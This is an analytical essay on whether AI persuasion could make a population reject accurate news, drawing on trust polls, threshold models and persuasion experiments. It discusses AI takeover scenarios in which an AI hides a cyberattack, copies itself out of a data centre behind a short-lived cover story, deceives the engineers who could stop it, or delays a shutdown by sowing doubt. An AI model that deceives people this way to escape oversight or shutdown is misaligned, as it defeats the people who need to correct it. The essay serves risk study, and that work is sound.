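# Could AI persuasion or deception override a population's trust in news and evidence?

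## What it would mean to override trust in news

Some accounts of how an advanced AI system could take power, or help a small group of people take it, include a step at which the public stops believing accurate news. In these scenarios, reporters publish correct information that anyone can read, but too few people believe it for the reporting to have any effect. Whether an AI could cause this depends partly on how well it can persuade people, but also on how people decide which news to accept, who runs the feeds, search engines and chatbots that carry news, and how well people can check a report that somebody has called fake.

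### The objection and the reply

Arguments over this step tend to start with a scenario in which an AI hides or denies a real event, such as a cyberattack it is carrying out. Critics answer that the AI would have to convince everyone on a platform such as X or Facebook that real news is fake, while journalists, officials and witnesses keep posting the opposite. Defenders of the scenario reply that an AI far more persuasive than any human propagandist might be able to convince a whole platform.

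TakeOverBench, a site that matches AI takeover scenarios to the capabilities they would need, includes one called *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation*. In this scenario, an AI steers events through communication, social engineering and long-range planning. According to the site, such scenarios "become possible" once AIs have those capabilities. That leaves open how likely the scenario is and whether persuasion of the required strength can exist at all.

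The critic's objection relies on four premises: accurate reports reach people, people who see the reports believe them unless someone talks them out of it, the plan works only if nearly everyone changes their mind, and no system can change that many minds. The capability reply disputes only the last premise. If far fewer people would be enough, the objection weakens even if no AI has superhuman skill at persuasion. An AI that hides an event so that reports never reach anyone has nobody to convince, though it does have to block every other route by which the news could arrive.

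The reply also has a weakness, because it assumes that an AI's persuasiveness keeps improving with its capability. An AI writing to a stranger does not know what she remembers, whom she trusts or what she saw that morning. More intelligence lets it consider more messages but does not supply those facts, so its success rate could level off well below the level the scenario requires. An AI that had talked to her every day for a year would be better placed to persuade her because it would know more of these facts.

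*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have every incentive to trust what an AI tells them, so a salesman working on a customer is the wrong picture of persuasion. ("Misaligned" means that an AI's aims differ from those its developers intended.) The main question is then whether people notice that some of what the AI tells them is wrong and care enough to look into it. This seems a stronger argument than the usual one, because people consult the AI first and it no longer has to win an argument against the newspapers. But the AI needs a long record of useful answers, and users who seldom compare those answers with anything else.

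### Who would be doing it

AI might override a population's trust in news without having aims of its own. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay labelled as speculation, considers AI takeover without an AI agent behind it. It quotes Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, who imagined a system that would take any conclusion and target audience a user entered and return the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. The examples in the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy of the essay include "analyzers", which would extend the focus groups and message tests that political campaigns already run, and "feeders", which would build on the daily feeds from which most people already get their news.

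A third kind of actor, the owner of a platform or a model, would need to build the least. *Believe Me*, a newsletter essay on AI and journalism, says the power lies in the "last mile" between news and reader, the layer that influences which stories a person gets and how they are framed. When a newspaper slants a story, everyone can see the same slanted story. *Believe Me* points out that an AI system could write a different version for each reader, and that a version slanted only by omission contains no false statement for a fact-checker to refute.

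These actors face different obstacles, so evidence about one does not carry over to another. A feed's owner can order changes to it. A political party that uses AI has money and accounts but does not control what else its audience reads. A misaligned AI would first have to gain control of accounts or a feed, probably without its developers noticing. A study of how much a feed can change opinions is not evidence about whether an AI could gain that control.

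### What counts as an override

In these scenarios, an override happens when a large share of a population rejects a well-attested report that it would otherwise have accepted, even though accurate information is available, and the rejection lasts long enough to change what happens. A report is well attested when several independent sources confirm it.

In a hypothetical case, a dam fails at night above a town of 50,000 people, and the water will reach the town in three hours. The water authority announces the failure, two newspapers with their own reporters at the site confirm it, and a university's river gauges show the surge.

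- **Share of people.** Two hundred residents who call the warning a hoax are a problem for the police, but most of the town still leaves. How large the share must be depends on the decision at stake.
- **Strength of the evidence.** If the only source were one anonymous post, ignoring it would be reasonable. An override means that people reject the authority, the newspapers and the gauges together.
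- **Duration.** Doubt that lasts ten minutes costs little here, and doubt that lasts three hours is fatal. For a disputed election the relevant period might be weeks.
- **Consequence.** If the residents disbelieve the warning and the army drives them out anyway, their disbelief has changed nothing.

The rest of the definition excludes some similar cases. A resident who has never believed the water authority had no trust for a campaign to override. And if a government cuts the phone lines and stops the presses, the town is uninformed because of censorship, an old technique that doesn't require persuasive AI.

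People who debate this question also often conflate several outcomes that a researcher would measure differently. Suppose a dam fails one night and the news reports it. One resident accepts that the dam failed but believes saboteurs blew it up, when in fact the concrete gave way. He holds a false belief but still gets into his car. His neighbour doubts one true report: she decides that the footage of the breach is AI-generated and goes back to bed. A third resident distrusts news in general and has said for years that the papers lie about everything, but he still packs a bag as soon as he reads the headline. A fourth gave up newspapers last year and relies on a different source. She asks a chatbot whether her street is safe, which may help or harm her depending on its answer.

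Only the neighbour who went back to bed rejected a well-attested report, which is what an override requires, and a great many people would have to do the same. The other outcomes can lead to hers. A chatbot could tell people that the authority is carrying out a planned release of water, and that false story would keep them at home as effectively as the belief that the footage is fake. But an experiment showing that AI makes people believe false things, or a survey showing that they distrust journalists, does not by itself show that they would reject a well-attested report.

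### Why people accept news they cannot check

When a town's newspaper reports a flood, almost nobody in the town can inspect the dam. Residents judge the report by indirect signs, the most familiar of which is the newspaper's reputation. If it has been right about road closures and school budgets for years, they are more inclined to believe it about the flood.

People also judge news by whether sources agree. They tend to believe what "everyone is saying", which psychologists call social proof, according to an ArcaMax article on swarms of AI-run accounts. But agreement is good evidence only when the sources are independent. Twenty accounts repeating one post add no evidence, yet they look like twenty independent sources. The article warns that persistent repetition like this can make a view seem mainstream even after someone has debunked the individual claims.

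People also rely on those they know. A call from a sister who lives upstream probably counts for more than any headline, and strangers online have trouble imitating it. Finally, people rely on direct experience, which in this case means hearing the river.

An actor who wanted the town to stay in bed would have to overcome all of these at once, and overcoming one would help little with the others. A thousand fake residents, for example, would not discredit a sister who is on the scene. People have far less protection against deception about other kinds of events. If a bank is secretly insolvent, or an AI company has concealed a failed safety test, most people have no relative on the scene and can see nothing from the window, so they depend on reputation and agreement alone. An override is easier to imagine for events like these, which would include many of the events in AI takeover scenarios.

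### What trust surveys measure

If so much depends on reputation, low trust in the media would seem to make an override easier. The polling company Gallup found that 33% of Americans have a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the media, up from 28% the year before (Saad, 2026, *U.S. Media Trust*; Fischer, 2026, *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*). Fischer reported that trust rose from 8% to 22% among Republicans and stood at 50% among Democrats. In the 1970s the overall share was between 68% and 72%, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* (2025).

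But the measured level of trust depends heavily on the question. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) also draws on a survey from September 2026, in which 62% of adults had at least some trust in information from national news organisations, 75% in information from local ones, and 38% in information from social media sites. Gallup asks about the mass media "in general" and whether they report the news "fully, accurately and fairly", in the wording reprinted by Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low* (2025). Someone who thinks that newspapers get their facts right but leave out one side has good reason to answer "not very much". Pew, by contrast, asks about information from a particular kind of outlet and counts "some" trust as trust.

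The answers also change faster than beliefs about particular events plausibly could. Pew's figure for national news fell from 67% to 56% between March and September 2025, then rose to 62%. Some of the movement may be noise. Gallup's 2025 poll had 1,000 respondents and a margin of error of 4 points, so the difference between two such polls has a margin of nearly 6 points, which is more than the latest rise.

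None of this measures whether people believe a given report. Pew Research Center's *Majorities in Both Parties Say Media Criticism Keeps Politicians in Check* (2026) found that 80% of Americans think criticism from news organisations keeps political leaders from doing things they shouldn't. If this survey and Gallup's describe the same public, at least 47% of adults lack general trust in the media but still think its criticism restrains politicians. Criticism probably couldn't have that effect if people thought the reporting behind it was invented.

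*GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which readers of a German newspaper, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, said they trusted it less but relied on it more. In early 2025, 17,199 readers, most of them subscribers, took one of two picture quizzes. One group had to identify which pictures were AI-generated and got 28% of the answers right. The control group had to name the countries where the pictures were taken and got 88% right. The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation and slightly less trusting of every outlet in the survey, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself. Yet they visited its site 2.5% more often than the control group over the next three days, and more of them were still subscribers five months later.

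The researchers explain this with a simple model. Readers want accurate signals, and each outlet's signal has some variance, or noise. Generative AI adds an amount Δ to the noise of an ordinary outlet, but only αΔ, with α between 0 and 1, to that of an outlet that can filter out fakes. The better outlet becomes less reliable, so trust in it falls, but its advantage over the others grows by (1 − α)Δ, so demand for it can rise. The experiment is limited because its participants subscribed to a respected newspaper, and such people are the most likely to turn to one when they are worried. Participants also weren't asked to doubt a particular story. Still, the experiment is a reason not to treat a fall in stated trust as a fall in the use of reliable news.

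### How to read an effect size

Persuasion researchers usually report effects in percentage points, meaning the average shift on a 0–100 scale of belief or attitude compared with a control group. This figure is easy to misread as the share of people converted.

The German results look larger or smaller depending on the unit. The quiz raised concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average), which Campante and colleagues call a large increase. On the survey's own scale of 0 to 6, the increase was 0.22, or less than 4 points out of 100. Nearly everyone was already close to the top of the scale, so the answers had little spread, and a small movement was a sizeable fraction of it. The subscription result can also be stated in two ways, as retention 1.1 percentage points higher or as a cancellation rate a third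 lower. Because a reader either keeps a subscription or drops it, these points count people, unlike those on the concern scale, and amount to about 11 more subscribers kept for every 1,000.

The same average shift in belief can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose 1,000 residents below the dam rate their belief in the warning from 0 to 100, anyone above 50 leaves, and a campaign of fakes lowers the average rating by 10 points. If everyone started at 80, they may all have dropped to 70, and everyone still leaves. The average also falls by 10 points if 125 people drop from 80 to 0 and the rest don't move, but then those 125 stay behind. If the residents were unsure and all started at 55, a uniform 10-point drop puts them at 45 and nobody leaves.

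## How many people would have to be convinced

How many people an AI would have to convince depends on what the AI, or whoever is using it, wants to achieve. Suppose the 1,000 residents below a dam are told to evacuate, and a hoax keeps 125 of them in bed. Those 125 are in great danger, but the evacuation still goes ahead. Somebody who wanted the whole town to stay put would have to convince far more people. The usual objection to an override assumes that an AI would always have to persuade nearly everyone.

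### The objection in numbered steps

The objection's four premises leave out what people do once they believe a report. With those steps filled in, it runs like this:

1. Accurate reports of what the AI is doing reach the public.
2. People who see the reports believe them unless someone talks them out of it.
3. People who believe the reports act on them.
4. Even a small share of the population can stop the plan by acting.
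5. So the plan works only if the AI talks nearly everyone out of believing the reports.
6. No AI can do that.
7. So the plan fails.

Steps 3 and 4, about action, are both true in some cases. A technician who believes that an AI has taken over the servers in her building can cut the power without asking anyone. The AI would have to deceive every technician with access to the switch, so in that case the objection is about as strong as it looks. But if a government has cancelled an election, one believer can do very little, and even a million may do nothing if each waits for the others.

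In simple cases the number of people an actor needs is a matter of arithmetic.

| What the actor wants | Who has to reject the true report |
|---|---|
| To win a referendum it would otherwise lose by 54 to 46 | Just over 4 voters in every 100, if they switch sides |
| To keep a president in office when removal takes two-thirds of a 100-seat chamber | 34 members |
| To prevent a conviction when 12 jurors must agree | One juror |
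| To hold up a shutdown order for a week | The official who signs it, for that week |
| To rule for years on a false account of how it took power | Probably most of the people whose work and obedience it needs |

The referendum needs a majority, but 46 voters in 100 were already on the actor's side. Disagreement is enough in the chamber and the jury room. Two conflicting accounts may lead the official who signs the shutdown order to wait, even if she believes nothing false. Only the last aim plainly requires overriding a population's trust, since 34 legislators or 4 voters in 100 are not a large share of a population.

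### Why believers may not act

People are least likely to act on what they believe when acting alone is dangerous or useless. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied choices such as whether to join a strike or a riot, where what each person stands to gain or lose depends on how many others take part. He defined a person's threshold as the proportion of the group they would have to see join before they joined too, so someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone.

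His best-known example has 100 people in a square, one with each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so only one person riots. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

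In general, let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the original crowd, two people have a threshold of 1 or lower, three have a threshold of 2 or lower, and so on, so somebody is always ready to join. In the altered crowd, the only person with a threshold of 1 or lower has already joined, so nobody else joins.

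Suppose the 100 people work for an AI company, and a newspaper has correctly reported that the company hid a failed safety test. All of them believe the report, and their thresholds for walking out run from 0 to 99. If someone makes the second person doubt the report enough to wait for one more colleague, only the first person walks out. The other 99 stay, though 98 of them believe the report as much as before.

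Friendships can change whether a person joins. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man with a threshold of 50% sees 48 people out of 100 rioting and holds back. But if friends count double with him, and 15 of his 20 friends in the crowd have joined, he in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. When Granovetter's co-worker Douglas Danforth simulated crowds with friendships, mass action was easier to prevent than to start. The crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 most often ended with a single rioter, while the crowd with the gap rarely got past five or ten.

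That probably makes a saboteur's job look easier than it is. The saboteur would have to know whose threshold is 1, and even that person may not know. The people in Granovetter's model also follow their thresholds with unnatural precision, never joining at 24% if their threshold is 25%. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let simulated people make mistakes, about 3% of the time on average, so that some joined too early and others dropped out. They drew groups from a population with an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of about 12%. Granovetter had found that, at this spread, a slight change could turn a riot of about six people into one of nearly 100. With exact thresholds, a quarter of the groups of 100 reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With occasional mistakes, almost all groups of 100 reached it within 25 rounds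 and almost all groups of 1,000 within 10, while groups of 10 stayed unpredictable.

So in a country of millions, putting off a few hesitant people probably wouldn't stop a protest that many people wanted to join. Anyone trying to stop it would have to make people in general more reluctant, which is close to mass persuasion, or settle for slowing them down. These results come from models, though, and Macy and Evtushenko point out that Granovetter's article contained no empirical test.

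### Knowing that others know

Granovetter assumed that everyone can see how many others have joined, but someone deciding whether to go to a protest next Saturday has to guess, and her guess depends on what she thinks other people know. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) distinguishes private from common knowledge. If the residents of an apartment building each watch a vandal through a crack in the curtains, their knowledge is private, because they all know about him but none knows that the others do. Knowledge is common when everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that they know it, and so on without end.

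Nobody can think through an endless series, so De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people infer it when an event is public. In one of their two studies, participants watched videos of scenes such as two security guards seeing a coffee spill. When the guards saw it in full view of each other, 89.5% of participants agreed that a very long chain of "he knows that she knows" was justified. When each guard saw it from a hiding place, 17.5% agreed, although the correct figure would have been zero. The participants were only judging what fictional characters knew. But the researchers also cite earlier experiments in which people could take a risk that paid off only if a partner took it too. People were more willing to take it when they had learned of the opportunity from a public signal rather than a series of private messages.

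The psychologist Steven Pinker applies the idea to dictatorships. He argues that nearly all citizens of a repressive state may despise it and still do nothing, because each hides his opinion and thinks the others are loyal (Pinker, in *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge*, an excerpt from his 2025 book). According to Pinker, China's censors leave criticism of the government alone and remove posts that could coordinate action, even when the person posting about a protest opposes it. If he is right, a government can keep control while hardly anyone believes what it says. Someone trying to prevent a mass response to a true report could leave the report alone and change what people think their neighbours make of it, for instance with a synthetic consensus, a false appearance that many independent people hold a view. This would not be an override, because people would still accept the report.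 It could have the same effect, at least where acting alone is risky, but an AI hiding on somebody's servers would not have a dictator's police to create that risk.

Common knowledge can also work against a deceiver, because one public event can create it in an evening. *The problem with common knowledge*, a review of Pinker's book, describes his account of Joe Biden's 2024 debate performance. Polls suggest that most voters already thought Biden mentally unfit and that the debate changed few minds, but afterwards everyone knew that everyone else had seen it, and he withdrew four weeks later. This case alone can't establish why he withdrew. If Pinker's reading is correct, a deceiver who relies on people not knowing one another's views has to prevent every such event, and a front-page story that the whole town reads could be one.

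### Committed minorities

Some people cite experiments on tipping points as evidence that a quarter of a population is enough to change what the rest think. The main source is *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired members at random and showed each pair a picture of a face, and both typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Members saw only their own and their partner's choices, and didn't know the group's size. Every group soon settled on one name.

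The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the total, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name by the last round. In each of the five groups where they made up between 25% and 31%, at least 72% of the others switched. The largest minority to fail was 21% and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference. Centola told Scientific American, in *The 25% Revolution*, that a minority of 24% has hardly any visible effect, and that its members can't tell how close they are to the threshold.

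Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal value. In their model, the figure rises when people take more past encounters into account, though it stays well below half. Their participants also had no attachment to the old name, whereas people outside a laboratory are often attached to their habits. When the researchers added a bias towards the existing convention to the model, the minority needed was only marginally larger, but they didn't test this on people.

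A bigger difference between the experiment and an override is that a face in a picture has no true name, and participants switched names because matching paid, without having to believe anything. Whether a dam has failed is a matter of fact, and a resident who can hear the river gains nothing by agreeing with neighbours who deny that it failed. So the experiment is better evidence about what people will say in public, or which source they will treat as normal to cite, than about whether they will reject a well-attested report. In a town of 50,000, a quarter is also 12,500 people, who would all have to never waver unless fake accounts could stand in for them. The same result suggests that a quarter of the town insisting on the truth might win back a majority that had gone along with a lie.

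### When it becomes too late

The number of people an actor needs to deceive also depends on how long the deception has to last. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), argues that the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much. This could come years before any AI held political power. In one of his three examples, AI is not very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have ruined collective judgement "in the relevant places", and nobody can get AI projects or governments to take the risk seriously. Those places contain far fewer people than a social media platform does.

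A reader later objected that no such date exists independently of what people can do about it. Whether a falling ball can still be caught, for example, depends on the net available, and a stronger net moves the point at which it is too late. Kokotajlo agreed, but said he had defined the point relative to a group with some influence to lose. He said he would label the single date a simplified model if he revised the essay. He also explained that he measures the loss against the influence the group has now, so the point can't already have passed. In another exchange, he said the subtitle of his *Persuasion Tools* essay, which referred to an AI takeover without general intelligence or agency, was a mistake in retrospect. The essay was less alarming than its subtitle. Its abstract on the Center on Long-Term Risk's site predicts that persuasion tools will improve slowly, that defences will improve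 too, and that collective judgement will get worse, though not massively.

The reader's correction makes the idea more useful because we then have to say who is responding and with what. The water from the broken dam arrives three hours after the warning. A family that needs 40 minutes to get away can disbelieve the warning for two hours and 20 minutes and still survive. A hospital that needs two hours to move its patients can disbelieve it for only one hour. If a hoax discredits the warning for 90 minutes, the family can still escape, but the hospital can't move everyone in time unless army helicopters can empty the wards in the 90 minutes left.

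### What the critic can still say

A critic can accept all this and still defend much of the objection, because some aims need broad belief. A ruler who needs millions of people to keep working, paying taxes and reporting their neighbours can't achieve that by making one juror doubtful, and confusion is a poor basis for getting people to do any of these things.

Institutions also have their own information. The water authority monitors the dam with its own gauges, and a bank's engineers can see transfers failing whatever the public believes. To deceive them, an AI would have to tamper with the instruments, which takes hacking more than persuasion. If the police can clear the town or the engineers can disconnect the network, it may not matter that most of the public thinks the alarm is a hoax. But many officials have no such instruments. A minister deciding whether to shut down an AI company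 depends on reports from others, as the public does.

People who doubt a warning may still act on it. Someone who wants to minimise expected losses should take a precaution when p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability that the warning is true, L is the loss from ignoring a true warning, and C is the loss from taking the precaution. If drowning is 1,000 times as bad as a wasted night in a school gym, residents warned of a flood should leave whenever p is above 0.1%. A campaign that made all of them 90% sure the warning was a hoax should therefore fail to keep any of them at home. People don't always weigh risks this way, but doubt is more useful to a deceiver when the precaution is more burdensome. If disconnecting a payment network costs $60 million and a real attack would cost $100 million, the operator should disconnect it only when p is above 60%, so an AI could remove her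 reason to act by lowering her estimate from 90% to 50%. The responses that takeover scenarios call for, such as shutting down profitable systems or removing a government, are mostly burdensome, so in those cases a deceiver may need only to create doubt.

Confused people may also turn to whichever authority they already obey. That defeats the plan if the authority is honest and well informed, but it helps an authority that is itself seizing power.

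### Six hours or several years

Suppose an AI needs six hours to copy itself out of a company's data centre. Its cover story only has to last that long, so a fake that experts expose the next morning would be good enough. The AI would need to deceive only the few engineers and officials who could stop the copying in time. Most of the public's beliefs wouldn't affect the outcome, so overriding the whole population's trust in news would be of little use to the AI, even if it could do so. On this timescale, public disbelief matters mainly when the public itself has to act quickly, as in an evacuation or on polling day.

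An override lasting years could be worth far more, since it could protect a stolen election or a hidden crime for as long as it held, but it is also much harder to keep up. Witnesses come forward, courts obtain documents, and people notice things for themselves. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance of an event public and well documented enough to make the false story collapse. The chance that the story survives for five years is then 0.95 to the power of 60, or under 5%. If the actor can get the monthly chance of collapse down to 0.5%, the story has a 74% chance of lasting. Real months are not independent, because an audience that has learned to dismiss a newspaper may dismiss its next report too. Still, the calculation suggests that a lasting override would depend on keeping the monthly chance of collapse low. Control over courts, archives and the channels that carry news could lower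 it a great deal, while being more persuasive on the first day does little to lower it.

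## How persuasive AI is in conversation, and how long the effect lasts

Someone who controls no courts, archives or news feeds can still use a chatbot to try to persuade people. Researchers have measured the effects of such conversations in experiments with tens of thousands of participants. In writing, AI is already more persuasive than the best human persuaders they have tested, but most of the change in people's views fades within a year.

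### AI against champion debaters

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which combined the results of earlier experiments, found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between people and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Results varied widely with the setting, and models did better in interactive exchanges than with single messages.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT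 about something unrelated to politics. The AI persuaders were models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, instructed to argue from facts and evidence. There were five groups of human persuaders, and all but the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuaders | Selection and preparation | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | None | 4.7 |
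| Professional canvassers (19) | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople (87) | Top performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters (56) | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters (43) | The same debaters after about 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
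| AI | Instructions to use facts and evidence | 13.9 |

The AI figure is an average for the first two experiments. Even though the debaters had chosen the issues, AI led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points in their own experiment and by 4.6 points when the researchers pooled all three. The coaching tool let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments matched the average AI, and the best of them reached an estimated 9.9 points.

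Among participants who initially opposed the position their partner argued for, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. These figures show the share of people who switched sides, unlike the averages in the table, but someone who moved only from 45 to 55 would count as switching.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. They decided after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a control group, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. So the AI changed what people did as well as what they said, although giving away part of an unexpected £1 is very easy.

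The set-up probably favoured the AI somewhat. The human debaters couldn't type while waiting for a reply, and they couldn't paste in prepared answers because the researchers had disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, so the result doesn't show that an AI could out-argue a friend or relative.

### Ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers followed up with their participants. Of those in the three policy experiments, 2,782 (69%) rated the same proposals again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among these people, AI had originally moved opinion by 12.9 points, and the effect was now 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor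 the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later.

About six-sevenths of the AI's effect had therefore disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up, though they found no sign that uneven dropout explained the AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points over humans. The follow-up was realistic in one respect, because during those months the participants read the news, talked to friends and heard other arguments, much as people would in a country where accurate information stayed available.

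Shorter follow-ups suggest that much of the loss comes early. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a preprint of a study later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking at that rate, almost nothing would remain after ten months, but about 14% did in the 2026 study. The studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with a steep early drop followed by a small lasting effect. Changes to some beliefs may last longer. In earlier research on talking people out of conspiracy theories, the reduction in belief was largely intact after two months.

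Fading hardly matters to a deceiver who needs to fool people for only a few hours, but a ruler who wants people to reject a true account for years would have to keep persuading them. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or build on it. If a monthly conversation always added 12.9 points and 39% of the accumulated shift lasted until the next one, the shift would level off at about 21 points right after each conversation and 8 points just before the next. Daily conversations might shift beliefs further, or people might tire of the arguments.

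### Why the AI won

Most of the AI's lead seems to come from speed and volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (an estimated difference of 0.0 points). The limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved.

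The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their conversation partner had lied (the correlation was 0.05). So participants in these experiments did little to screen out falsehoods, which is worrying for anyone who hopes people will notice when an AI deceives them.

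*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) removed one ingredient of a persuasive conversation at a time. An AI tried to talk participants out of a conspiracy theory they believed in, with an average belief rating of about 82 out of 100. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points, compared with only 3.8 points when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. Presenting the exchange as a debate, telling the AI to inform rather than persuade, and halving the length of its replies each made no detectable difference, although the shorter replies reduced the number of claims from about 26 per conversation to 18.

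The result for shorter replies is compatible with the explanation based on the volume of claims. In the other study, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points when its claims fell from 37 to 12, or about 2.6 points per halving. At that rate, going from 26 claims to 18 should reduce the effect by about 1.5 points, and the *Just the Facts* experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points. This is a rough check because the two teams counted claims differently. It's also possible that a few well-chosen facts produce most of the effect, and that an AI making more claims is simply more likely to include them.

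A single AI-written message can keep most of a conversation's persuasive effect. In a second experiment, Costello and colleagues found that a message written for the individual kept an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect. The 2025 study had found that talking to an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it, so the message kept about two-thirds of the effect. This matters for persuasion at scale because a message takes a minute to read, while a conversation takes a quarter of an hour.

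If AI persuades people mainly with facts, someone who wants to discredit a true report is at a disadvantage, because the best evidence supports the report. They could still have an AI invent evidence or select true details that give a false impression.

### Arguing for something false

British policy proposals have no right answer, so experiments on them can't show whether AI is as persuasive when the facts are against it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI that argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

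The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which researchers had removed almost all safeguards. Participants' belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it, a difference in size that was not statistically significant. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results, so its safeguards gave little protection. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than the arguments against it, and their trust in AI rose more after they heard the arguments for it.

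Arguing against the theory did seem to make large shifts more likely. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against it, compared with 7% when the AI argued in favour. An override needs shifts of about that size. For example, someone who is 95% sure that a report of a dam failure is true has to move by more than 45 points to think it is probably false.

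The false beliefs were also easy to correct when the correction came straight away. After the conversation promoting the theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But a real propagandist wouldn't admit the deceit, and the people he had misled might see a correction days later, if at all, while his chatbot was still answering their questions.

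Costello and colleagues then told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect fell to 4.6 points when it promoted a theory but stayed at about 11 when it argued against one. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the AI didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it instead. But even when it followed the instruction, it was only 64% as effective as it had been without the accuracy rule. The remaining effect came largely from true statements that the AI selected or combined to suggest a false conclusion. Fact-checkers would struggle with this, as they would with a news summary slanted only by omission.

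In the last experiment, the researchers tested four newer models with instructions that allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 23.2 points, xAI's Grok 4 by 20.9 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14.0 points. So developers can build a capable model that resists this use, but that doesn't stop someone who can pick a different model.

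Participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2. The changes were much smaller when the AI argued for the theory. Claude and Grok each increased the share willing to post in favour by just under 9 points, and neither increase was quite statistically significant. Many people apparently came to believe a theory more strongly without becoming willing to support it publicly. If that holds outside the experiment, a falsehood planted in private conversations would spread slowly from person to person, and a deceiver would need fake accounts to create the appearance of public agreement. However, the posts were hypothetical,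 because the researchers thought it unethical to encourage people to publish conspiracy theories.

### Warning people in advance

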